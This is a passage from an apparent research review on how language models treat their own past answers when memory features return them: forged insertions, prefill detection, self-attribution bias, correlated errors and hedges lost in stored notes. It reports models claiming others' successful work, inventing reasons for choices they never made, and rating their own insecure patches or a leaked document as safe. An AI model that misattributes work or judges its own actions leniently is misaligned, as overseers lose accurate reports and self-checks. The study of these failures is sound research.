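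A model may also drop an inserted opinion without noticing that it wasn't its own. In 28% of cases with complete earlier answers, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but claimed all the text as its own. In 4% it flagged the insertion but kept to the inserted opinion, and in more than 60% it kept to the inserted opinion without flagging it.

When another model had reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it were 4.7 times higher, but the rewording had no clear effect on whether Opus 4.5 returned to its own view. When the text argued against Opus 4.5's preference, the odds of flagging it were only 1.7 times higher, but the odds that Opus 4.5 would return to its own view were 32 times higher.

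The pattern for departing from the text held in all eight models, though less strongly. Not all of them were sensitive to style. Rewording an insertion did not affect whether Gemini 3 Flash flagged it. When Wang and colleagues had the insertions rewritten in pirate dialect, as a deliberately absurd test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 99.7% of them, while DeepSeek V3 accepted practically all of its 2,076 as its own.

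Suppose someone forges the note "I'd choose B" and Ana's assistant answers "A" in June. The assistant might have recognised the forgery, or it might equally have reconsidered the databases and preferred A. A researcher who counted every such reversal as the model disowning the note would overestimate how well models recognise their own words. Memory features that reword what they store make this problem worse, because they remove the style that the Claude models relied on and leave the opinion intact.

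### Checking words against an intention

A model can do something more like remembering when its activations from before the words in question are still available. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say that word, the models typically answered that it was an accident.

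Lindsey then repeated the test, but first recorded the pattern that appears when a model is about to talk about bread and added it to the activations from before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to accept "bread" as intended, and it invented an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Across 50 sentence-word pairs, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. Adding the pattern only after the forced word, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect. This suggests that the model was comparing the word with what it had been about to say, not just reacting to the idea of bread.

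Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B. When told to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the model settles on a topic before it writes anything. If the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", the model could report afterwards that someone had supplied this opening, called a prefill. They then replaced the stored activations for the request with those for "Describe haggis". Before the swap, the probability that the model would report a prefill ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. After it, the probability was 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four. The opposite swap could make the model deny having chosen an answer that it had chosen freely.

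The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when giving the verdict. The part of the swapped activations that tracks surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict. A model's lower entropy on its own text therefore depends on a different process from its ability to say "that wasn't me", and isn't evidence of that ability.

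Both experiments took place within single conversations, but they suggest what a memory feature would have to return. Activations depend on the weights and the text, so if the same model received Ana's March question along with the answer, it could largely recompute what it had been inclined to say and compare the answer with that. It couldn't do this from "Recommended A over B" alone, because the question would be missing. Even with the whole exchange, the comparison would show only that the model was likely to give that answer, so a forger who guessed the answer correctly would pass.

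### Claiming successes and disowning failures

The quality of past work can also affect whether a model claims it. Wang and colleagues gave models records of attempts to repair real software, some by the model itself and some by others, and asked whose work it was. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim the attempts that had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, claimed it, and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

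Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error, disowning nearly all the records, including most of its own successful ones. When the question included an explanation of how insertion works and what signs to look for, its balanced accuracy on these records rose from 54% to 86%. The testing software had accidentally left hidden tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as proof that the text wasn't its own. A memory feature also adds dates, headings and labels, which could mislead a model in the same way.

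Models also readily disown misconduct. Wang and colleagues presented 500 invented records of AI agents doing things like sabotaging research to Opus 4.5, which answered "not me" to 88% of them. Those answers were correct, but the experiment included no records of real misconduct by Opus 4.5, so it can't show whether the model recognised that it hadn't written the text or would have denied any serious wrongdoing.

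Nobody has shown that this preference for successes extends to stored notes. If it does, the assistant would claim the figure of 10,000 writes a second as its own while the figure looked right, and would be more likely to treat it as someone else's once Ana's test showed 6,000. That is when she most needs the assistant to answer for the figure.

### Reasons for words it never wrote

People also defend choices they didn't make. In experiments on choice blindness, a person picks one of two photographs of faces, the experimenter secretly swaps them, and the person explains why she preferred the face she had rejected. Wu (2026) did the same with pairs of AI-written answers in *Aligning to Illusions*, and fifty people noticed only 9% of 200 swaps.

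Wu then had 15 language models choose between two answers and falsely told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. The models had an advantage over the people because their original choice was still available to them. Even so, DeepSeek V3, which had called one answer "unhelpful and repetitive" in an earlier trial, praised the same text as "focused, clear, and relevant" after Wu told it that it had chosen that answer.

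Some models were much easier to mislead when their first reply gave only a choice, without reasons. DeepSeek R1 accepted the false attribution in 51.7% of these cases, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, while six still rejected the false attribution almost every time. Recognising a choice is also different from sticking to it. When Wu correctly named the choice the models had made but openly pressed them to change it, they gave way at a median rate of 91%.

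Memory features often store a conclusion without its reasons, so Wu's bare choices are a reasonable stand-in for a short note. If Ana misremembers and asks in June, "Why did you prefer B?", an assistant with the note "Chose A" may correct her or explain a preference it never had. Including the small orders in the note would probably help some models avoid this mistake, though Wu tested this only within one conversation.

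Inserted text can also lead a model to apologise for a mistake it never made. In a further test, Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 whether it was acceptable to wake a niece for school, and inserted an answer saying that it was immoral because it disturbed her sleep. The model reversed the verdict, saying its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". On such moral questions, and on questions about its own aims, it returned to its usual view far more often than on harmless preferences. But essentially none of its replies identified the inserted text as foreign, and it instead blamed the question or called the answer its own error.

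The blog post *Synthetic Ownership*, by rolibosch, gives an informal example. An automated agent pasted an invented conversation into a prompt as plain text, including a line in which the assistant said what it wanted from conversations. When asked about the word "want", the model replied that it had used the word "somewhat unreflectively". This is a single anecdote, but the model's invented reason for using the word fits Shkolnikov's controlled results. The post also claims that a model can't distinguish generated text from injected text at all, which the experiments on entropy and on prefills contradict.

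These explanations make it hard to judge ownership from a conversation. An assistant that tells Ana "I recommended B in March because I was focusing on price, but I've changed my mind" sounds committed to its earlier advice. If the March recommendation was forged, the assistant has explained and withdrawn a statement it never made. Researchers can catch this only by including some statements they know to be false, as Wu and Wang's team did.

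### Denying what the memory supplied

A model can also make the opposite mistake and deny its own past words or actions when the system has supplied them correctly. Opus 4.6 denied repairs it had made, and the smaller models in the word-pair test denied their own words. Neither case involved a product's memory feature, and the evidence about those features is mostly anecdotal.

A developer who keeps complete logs of a home-made assistant reports telling it that they had finished a course. The assistant replied that it hadn't known, because it had no memory of earlier conversations. Yet its context contained the developer's sentence about the course from six days before, with a label showing who had said it. About twenty hours later, the assistant brought up its retrieved memories without prompting. A search for particular phrases in 88 logged calls that contained memories found no other denial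 of this kind, but it may have missed some.

The assistant may have overlooked a passage at the end of a long context. It may have read the passage but not counted stored text as memory, in which case its statement that it had no memory was true in a narrow sense. It may also have repeated a stock phrase that is accurate for assistants without a memory feature. The developer had invited that phrase by adding "I don't know if you knew that."

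An experimenter could begin to separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Moving the stored text closer to the question should help if the model overlooked it. Changing the heading from "relevant memories" to "earlier messages in this conversation" should help if the model didn't count stored text as memory. The denial should become rarer when the user simply asks which course she took, if it is a stock phrase. The same changes would be worth trying on Ana's assistant before concluding that its reply, "I have no record of promising that", disowns the promise.

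## How ownership changes the weight of a past answer

If Ana's assistant takes the line "I'd choose A over B" to be its own, it might give the line more weight than it would give the same words from her consultant. People show a similar tendency, called choice-supportive bias, to think better of an option because they chose it. Researchers have looked for this bias in models by keeping an answer fixed and changing whose answer it appears to be. None of these studies showed a model an answer from an earlier session, so their results may not apply to Ana's case.

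### Keeping an answer that is in view

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second message gave Gemma advice supposedly from another model and let it keep or change its answer. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer, and could set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. Gemma's first answer stayed visible in its earlier turn in half of the conditions, and the researchers replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

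This comparison would be impossible with people, who remember what they have just said. The researchers could also measure Gemma's confidence in its first answer from the probabilities it gave the two options, without recording that confidence in the context.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Gemma never changed a visible answer unless the adviser disagreed. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave it no new information about the city.

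Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying the letter it saw. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its real answer in only 8.8%, so it was still taking the question into account. The researchers also tested whether the bias arose because text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. They invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the context, so that the facts and the earlier answer both appeared there. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the earlier answer was visible (17.2% of trials) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

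The bias disappeared when the model was told that the first answer came from another model. It then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The other model's answer seems to have stayed in the assistant's earlier turn, even though the new user message attributed it to another model. The supplement describes changes only to that second user message, which still refers Gemma to an answer it can see "above". Keeping the answer in the same place makes the result easier to interpret, but the new message also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown and invited Gemma to change that model's answer instead of its own. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result.

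### Giving in to disagreement

Gemma was also too easily moved by an adviser who disagreed. Suppose its confidence in its first answer is p and the adviser is right with probability q. If the adviser picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives the confidence that Gemma should have left:

p′ = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, p′ is about 63%, so Gemma should keep its answer. When the answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell by about 2.6 times as much as the rule prescribes. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch. When the advice agreed with Gemma, its confidence moved by only about 1.1 times the prescribed amount.

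Advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin flip, so the formula leaves confidence unchanged (p′ = p). Yet Gemma followed such an adviser more often than not when its answer was hidden from it and its initial confidence was below about 77%. When Gemma could see its answer, its confidence after disagreement was on average slightly higher than the formula gives, because the boost from seeing the answer masked its overreaction to disagreement. After subtracting that boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that disagreement moved Gemma's confidence by about twice the amount the formula gives.

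The balance between these tendencies varied by model. With no advice, GPT-4o changed a visible answer in 0.7% of trials and a hidden one in 35.2%. When the adviser disagreed, it changed a visible answer in 83.8% of trials and a hidden one in 87.9%, so seeing its own answer made little difference. An assistant like this might stick with database A until Ana's consultant says "B", then drop A even though the consultant gave no argument.

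### Marking its own work

A model that takes a piece of work as its own may also judge it too kindly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models on tasks such as reviewing code and assessing the risk of an action. They compared three setups: the model judged work shown in a user's message in a fresh context, judged work in its own previous turn, or produced and judged the work in a single reply. The models tended to rate the same work as more correct or less risky when it appeared in the assistant's turn, though not every model did so on every task.

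For code, the researchers could check the ratings against the project's own tests. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen passing patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. When GPT-5 judged its own patches in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one reply.

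The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones. Khullar and colleagues also got models to write insecure patches by planting comments in the code. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared to be its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Letting models reason more before rating did not consistently reduce the bias.

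Position alone doesn't explain these results. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches in the assistant's turn, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across the coding tests, the bias was strongest when a model judged text it had written, and often vanished when another model had written it. This fits the evidence that models process their own text differently, though Khullar and colleagues did not establish what caused the bias. Some of the computer-use tests, however, showed a bias towards actions the model hadn't produced.

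Telling a model that it had written an insecure patch had little effect on its ratings. In the fresh context, the researchers described the patch as the model's own work or as another model's, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The researchers didn't try these descriptions on patches in the assistant's turn, where the description and the position could have conflicted as they did for Gemma.

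### When only the label changes

A larger experiment with labels also found a small effect. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed models a proposed answer and told them that they had written it, that another assistant had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Across 40 model versions, the same text scored an average of 0.105 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale when it was labeled as the model's own than when it was labeled as another assistant's (interval roughly 0.06 to 0.16), so the effect is probably real but tiny. Some of the gap may come from models rating an answer lower when it is attributed to another assistant. Compared with giving no author, the model's own label added about 0.06 points and the other assistant's label subtracted about 0.05, though the second difference could be chance.

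Satla and Nagaraj then asked for corrections. In the main comparison, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer that remained in the analysis, regardless of its label. The researchers had supplied these wrong answers, so the models were not correcting their own mistakes. The test might also have been too easy to reveal a bias, since every version scored perfectly. On 60 public reasoning questions, where models did make mistakes, final accuracy still differed between the two labels by at most about 1.5 percentage points, and the difference could have been due to chance in each of the three groups of models.

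A label can matter far more when the model has little other information. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) recorded eight models' views on 78 moral dilemmas, using a scale from 1 to 7. They then presented a dilemma again with a position the model hadn't preferred, attributing that position to the model, the user or another AI. A typical line was "Note that your previous answer was" followed by a number. This resembles a short memory note more closely than the other experiments do, although the note was false.

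GPT-4o adopted the planted position in 91% of cases when it was presented as the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 80%, 61% and 49%. Five other models, most of them newer, were much less susceptible. GPT-5.4 adopted only 12% of positions presented as its own previous answer, and Qwen 3.7 Max, the most susceptible of the five, adopted 42%. The adoption rates for positions presented as the model's own and as another AI's differed by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 27 for Qwen.

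Wang and Koch traced much of the effect to the word "your". On a subset of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted 80.6% of the positions with the full wording and 13.3% when the line kept "Note that" but dropped "your". For Qwen 3.7 Max, adding "your" to a neutral line raised the rate from 10.0% to 35.8%. GPT-5.4 responded about the same to every version.

### Whether the results conflict

Kumaran and colleagues found that naming another author removed a large bias, while Khullar and colleagues found that naming the model as author barely produced one. These results are compatible because the labeled text was in different positions. In Kumaran's study, Gemma's answer was in the assistant's turn, where a model would normally take it to be its own, and the label contradicted this. Khullar's labels were attached to text in a user's message, where nothing else suggested that the model had written it. A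 label may be able to cancel the impression of authorship that position creates, but not create that impression by itself.

GPT-4o's response to "your previous answer" shows that this can't be a general rule. But the label may count for more when the content gives the model less to judge by. A moral dilemma has no answer that the model can check, and the planted position was only a number. When a model judges a patch or corrects a reasoning problem, it can read the code or work through the problem again.

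Another experiment supports this explanation. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tried to talk Qwen3.5-27B out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time. With no earlier answer in view, 27.6% of its correct answers ended up wrong after a note naming a wrong option, and 40.2% did when the note also gave a false argument. Ni then placed the model's full worked answer before the note. The worked answer reduced the effect of the bare note by 22.3 percentage points when it appeared in the model's own turn, and by 22.2 points when it appeared in a user message as another participant's solution. For the note with the false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points.

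Ownership made no detectable difference there, though Ni couldn't rule out a difference of about five points. The worked answer included its reasoning, which was equally good whoever it was attributed to, whereas Gemma saw only a letter. Ni also tried quoting a bare conclusion from another participant, which would have been the closest match to Kumaran's test, but too many replies ran out of space for the comparison to be conclusive.

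| Experiment | What the model saw | Where it sat | What changed | Effect of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | A one-letter answer | The assistant's turn, apparently under both descriptions | Named author | The bias towards keeping the answer disappeared under another model's name |
| Khullar and colleagues, position | Code or an action | A user's message or the assistant's turn | Position | Kinder ratings in the assistant's turn, mostly for the model's own text |
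| Khullar and colleagues, label | An insecure patch | A user's message | Named author | Usually within half a point out of ten |
| Satla and Nagaraj | A supplied answer | The prompt | Named author | 0.105 points out of seven; no consistent difference in corrections |
| Wang and Koch | A position from 1 to 7 | The prompt | Named author | Large in GPT-4o; much smaller in most newer models |
| Ni | A full worked answer | The assistant's turn or a user's message | Position and named author together | None detected |

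The experiments also differ in models, tasks and what they count as an effect, so the explanation based on content remains a hypothesis. It doesn't explain why GPT-5 overrated its own bad patches even though it could read them in full. Testing the hypothesis would require one experiment that separately varied the position, the label, the actual author and the presence of reasons.

### The same words in a memory note

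None of these experiments returned a model's answer from an earlier session, so applying their results to retrieved statements is an inference. Text affected judgement most when the model had written it and it appeared in the model's own turn. Most memory products put old statements somewhere else, such as a tool result, and many reword them. Ana's assistant would then lack the strongest cue that the March advice was its own. It would probably judge that advice more even-handedly in June than in March, and be less inclined to keep it just because it was its own.

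That could help Ana, because a June session that reads the recommendation as a note may be more likely to notice if the assistant recommended A for a bad reason. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing work in a fresh session for a similar reason, although it doesn't directly measure whether changing sessions removes the model's blindness to its own errors. Khullar and colleagues also say developers can avoid the bias fairly easily by moving the work to a new context.

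The wording of the note could restore some of the effect. "Your previous recommendation was A" and "Previous recommendation: A" contain the same information about the databases, but the difference might decide whether a model like GPT-4o recommends A again. Newer models would probably be less affected. If the note also records the reasoning, Ni's results suggest that the model may be more likely to keep the answer, even a bad one, whoever the note names as its author. When Qwen had first answered wrongly, a bare note naming the right option led it to the correct answer in 80.2% of cases, but in only 23.3% when it was shown its own mistaken reasoning again.

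Instructions can have a similar effect to ownership. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) includes a prompt in the style of Mem0, a memory system for AI agents. The prompt supplies retrieved memories and tells the model to "avoid contradictions with previous turns". An assistant with this prompt might keep recommending A even if nothing in the note identified the advice as its own. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) places memories in a user message and, in one version, adds an instruction with the opposite aim, telling the model to treat them as context about earlier discussions and not as evidence for an answer.

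Compaction is harder to judge because Anthropic's software can return a summary in the assistant's role. The model would then still have the position cue. If it wrote the summary, the words would also be its own, though not the ones it originally used. Khullar and colleagues didn't study compaction, so it is unclear how much of the bias would remain.

An experimenter could test the inference by taking a recommendation the model gave in one session and returning it in another as an assistant message, a tool result or part of the system prompt. The experimenter would try each placement with "you said", with "another assistant said" and with no named author. If position matters as much as Khullar's results suggest, the model should rate the recommendation most favorably when it returns as an assistant message in its original words.

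### Stickiness and commitment

A model that keeps its earlier answer may be committed to it or merely biased towards it. Commitment also involves giving reasons and acknowledging a change of mind, so an assistant that drops its March recommendation of A and explains why may take more responsibility for that advice than one that keeps recommending A without explanation.

Kumaran's experiment couldn't detect this difference because the model had to reply "My final answer is" followed by a letter, so it couldn't defend its first answer or say that it had changed its mind. The rise in confidence also suggests bias. Someone who considers a question settled can decline to reopen it without becoming surer of the answer, but Gemma's confidence rose after it was shown only its own choice, as though that choice were new evidence.

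Kumaran and colleagues describe the effect as a drive for self-consistency, but they also suggest that a visible answer may stand in for the evidence behind it. In that case, Gemma might be treating its earlier answer as reliable testimony, and the effect would disappear under another model's name because Gemma had no reason to rely on that model as much. The statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown makes this hard to rule out. A fairer comparison would give Gemma the same track record for both sources and test whether it still favoured its own answer.

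The leniency Khullar and colleagues found is close to the opposite of taking responsibility. An engineer who answers for her code has particular reason to look for faults in it, because she will have to deal with the consequences. GPT-5 became worse at finding faults when the code was its own. If Ana's assistant did the same with its March advice, it would seem loyal to the advice but fail to tell her the advice was wrong.

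Wang and Koch call it "commitment" when a model favours the planted position over its original one. In these cases, they then argued for the original position and restated the planted one. GPT-4o still favoured the planted position 26% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 47% of the time. For GPT-4o, the rate was about 24% whether the position had supposedly come from itself, the user or another AI. A speaker with a commitment should defend her own view more firmly than a borrowed one, so GPT-4o's behaviour looks like simple persistence. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4o adopted few of the other AI's positions, and those may have been ones it already found attractive.

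An answer can also influence later ones even when the model had no reasons for it. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a forced "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn after a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked a different question about chess. Changing that word shifted the second answer in all 22 open models, though nobody had asked them to be consistent. Armstrong found a single direction in each model's activations that carried most of the influence. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left most of the effect.

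A simple mechanism could still produce commitment, since human commitments must depend on mechanisms too. But these answers influenced the models even though the experimenter chose them. Armstrong also didn't attribute the first answer to anyone else, so the effect may come from having an answer in the context rather than from owning it.

Failing to correct an error may also reflect habit. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares errors in a model's own output with the same errors presented as someone else's. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in another's, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. On one set of maths problems, they used almost three times as many words that signal a correction when the error was presented as someone else's. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after a model's own error made it more likely to correct itself.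 The models could evidently find the errors, and may have lacked practice at interrupting themselves. This fits habit better than commitment, because a person defending a claim wouldn't normally abandon it when someone added "However".

Ni's experiment comes closest to showing that a model responds to reasons. When Qwen could see its mistaken working, it switched to the right answer in 23.3% of cases after a note that contradicted it without explanation, but in 71.4% when the note explained why it was wrong. A committed speaker should also need more than a contradiction to change its answer. But reasons would also persuade someone weighing another person's solution, and Qwen relied on another participant's correct solution as much as on its own.

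Satla and Nagaraj suggest a more direct test. In one run, a model would produce an answer or plan and then receive verified evidence against it. Another run would start from an identical history that someone else had supplied. If the model revised the answer differently in the two runs, then having produced it would have an effect of its own. The experimenter should also let the model reply freely and record separately whether it keeps the answer, gives a reason that still holds despite the new evidence, and says that it has changed its mind. In Ana's case, the model would have to make its recommendation in one session and receive her new traffic figures in another.

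## How much evidence an earlier answer provides

Gemma became more confident in an answer after seeing that it had given the same answer before. If a model treats its past answers as testimony, some extra confidence may be reasonable, just as people can rely on their past conclusions as reports under the diary model. The right amount depends on how reliable the model was in the earlier session and how likely it was to make the same mistake in both sessions.

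### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Suppose Ana asks in June whether database A can handle 10,000 writes a second. The assistant works out an answer first, and only then does the memory feature show it the answer from March. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Before either session answers, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and the correct answer is the same in both months.
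- Each session is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct.
- With probability c, the March session simply repeats whatever the June session says. Otherwise it answers independently.
- Neither session has information that the other lacks.

March can't literally copy June, of course. The repeating is a simple way to model errors that the two sessions share.

On its own, the June answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it is right, March agrees with probability c + 0.7(1 − c), because March either repeats it or independently gets the question right. If June is wrong, March agrees with probability c + 0.3(1 − c). Bayes' rule combines these:

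P(June right | March agrees) = 0.7[c + 0.7(1 − c)] / {0.7[c + 0.7(1 − c)] + 0.3[c + 0.3(1 − c)]}

If the sessions are independent (c = 0), this is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If c = 0.8, it is 0.658 / (0.658 + 0.258), or about 72%, so the March answer adds only about two percentage points.

The March and June answers can differ only when they are independent. The probability that only the June answer is right is 0.7 × 0.3(1 − c), and the probability that only the March answer is right is 0.3 × 0.7(1 − c). These are equal, so disagreement lowers confidence to 50% for any c below 1. A higher c makes disagreement rarer, at about 8% of questions for c = 0.8 compared with 42% for c = 0, but the assistant should take it just as seriously.

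An earlier answer of this quality doesn't make the assistant right more often. The assistant keeps its answer if the March answer matches, and if the two differ, each is equally likely to be right, so its overall accuracy stays at 70%. But the assistant can use the disagreements to decide which questions to check.

The calculation also requires the June session to answer before it reads the note. A model's earlier answers can influence its later ones, so a model that reads the note first may just follow the note, and Ana would then learn very little from the agreement.

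### Why two sessions make the same mistakes

Sessions with the same weights can share errors without any copying. A model that is right 70% of the time on average may get some questions right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. For example, c is about 0.8 if the model gets seven questions in ten right 97% of the time and the other three right only 7% of the time. Asking again then mostly produces the same answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking a majority vote over more samples reinforces the error.

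In this calculation, c is also the correlation between one session being right and the other being right. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses such a correlation, ρ, to work out how many independent votes N attempts are worth:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes. With a correlation of 0.8, March and June together count as 1.1.

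Experiments with repeated answers suggest that c is well above zero. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers on five benchmarks from models with reasoning mode on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.38, below the 78.54 of a single call, because the runs often shared a misreading of the video.

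Replacing the model between March and June may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

None of these figures gives c for Ana's question, but her assistant's developer could estimate it by asking the model a set of yes-or-no questions, each in two fresh sessions. If the model is right 70% of the time, the two sessions should agree on 58% of questions when c = 0 and on about 92% when c = 0.8.

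Two independent sessions that both arrived at Ana's figure of exactly 10,000 would be better evidence than two that both answered yes to a yes-or-no question, because a number can be wrong in more ways. But 10,000 is a round number that a model could easily guess twice. Reasoning also narrows the range of guesses. Althoubi found that models gave only 43% to 65% as many different answers to open-ended questions when they reasoned as when they didn't.

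### When the March session knew more

The fourth assumption often fails. Ana may have pasted a benchmark report into the March conversation, or the assistant may have run a test, and the memory feature may have kept only the conclusion. Suppose the report made the March answer 95% reliable, while the June answer is based on general knowledge and is still 70% reliable. If the errors are independent, the same method gives the last column of this table.

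| March answer | Same information, c = 0 | Same information, c = 0.8 | March had a report and was 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with June | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| Disagrees with June | 50% | 50% | 11% |

If the assistant had the report in March and its answer then differs from its answer now, it should normally give up the current answer. A bare line such as "Database A: 10,000 writes/s" doesn't show which column applies. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that it had the report in March and that it was guessing independently. If the two answers disagree, the current one has a 33% chance of being right, so even the possibility of lost evidence is a reason to ask Ana or search the old chat before overruling the note.

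Losing the evidence also makes an error harder to correct. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, gave models shopping sums with a planted mistake, such as a wrong subtotal for some pens. A fresh session then received a short note and a message that identified the wrong subtotal without correcting it. Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 never recovered the correct total when the note contained only the wrong total, but they did at least 99% of the time when it listed the items and prices instead. Padding the total-only note to the same length didn't help.

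The note with only the wrong total was also worse than a blank one. Llama and Grok always declined to answer when the note was blank, but with the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both cases when they were allowed to. When the software required a number, they gave the wrong total from the note in 72% to 100% of cases.

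Suppose Ana mentions in June that the benchmark ran on faster disks than hers. An assistant with the benchmark's settings could try to adjust the figure, but one with just "10,000" could only repeat or withdraw it.

### How hedges get lost

The assistant may have told Ana in March that A *probably* handles 10,000 writes a second, but the stored note may leave out the "probably".

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested Mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to turn conversations into short facts. Kwon gave them five hedged wordings of a casual remark that someone called Alice had become an administrator. Both products stored all five as flat assertions, while a store that kept each message word for word preserved the hedges. Kwon also tried four language models inside Mem0, and each removed the hedge from at least four of the five remarks.

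To test how much the wording matters, Kwon then gave five models a note about Alice, a "viewer" with fewer rights than an administrator, and asked them to decide on requests for access. When the note read "Alice's clearance is admin", each model wrongly approved 81% of the requests, a figure that depended on the mix of requests. Attributing the claim to a user lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's rate to 47% but barely changed the other four. Attributing it to an official "system of record" left all five at 81%.

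When the note read "Alice is *probably* an admin", the two Claude models approved no requests and the other three approved between 24% and 40%. Hedges that report what others say reduced approvals less. With "Alice is *reportedly* an admin", four of the five models approved as many requests as they did with the flat assertion. Sonnet, the larger of the two Claude models, usually pointed out in its reasoning that nobody had verified the claim, but approved the request anyway.

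These agents relied on the notes but didn't quite treat them as testimony, since most hardly considered the source. The notes were about a third person and weren't the models' own earlier statements. If the result also holds for a model's own statements, putting "the assistant said" before Ana's figure will affect its weight less than dropping "probably" will.

### Facts that have gone out of date

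A true statement can also become false later. In another part of the same study, Kwon wrote conversations that mentioned Alice's administrator role early on and then moved to other subjects. When the conversation later said that she had lost the role, Mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved none of 16 requests. When she lost the role but the conversation didn't mention it, both products kept the old role as a plain fact, and the agent approved 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

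Users often do mention a change but don't say which earlier statement it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind and tests each with three questions. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. One question is whether the user still cycles, another is a request for a bike maintenance plan, which assumes that they do, and the third is a request for help planning the week's commute.

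Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models tested in spring 2026, with 55.2% of the 1,200 answers correct. When the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, it recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but rejected only 30% of questions that took the old fact for granted. Its scores were lower when the change affected the old fact indirectly, as the broken leg does.

LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the test, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks which old entries a new remark affects when it stores the remark. With this prototype, GPT-4o-mini answered 68.0% of the questions correctly, up from 8.7% when it read the conversations itself. It improved less on ordinary requests such as the commute plan, and still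 failed more than half of them.

The scenarios concern facts about users, but the assistant's own claims can go out of date in the same way. Ana might mention in May that the shop has moved to cheaper servers, which makes the 10,000 figure doubtful even though she didn't refer to it. If she then asks, "Since A handles 10,000 writes a second, how many servers do I need for the sale?", she is assuming the old figure still holds, and models handled this kind of question worst.

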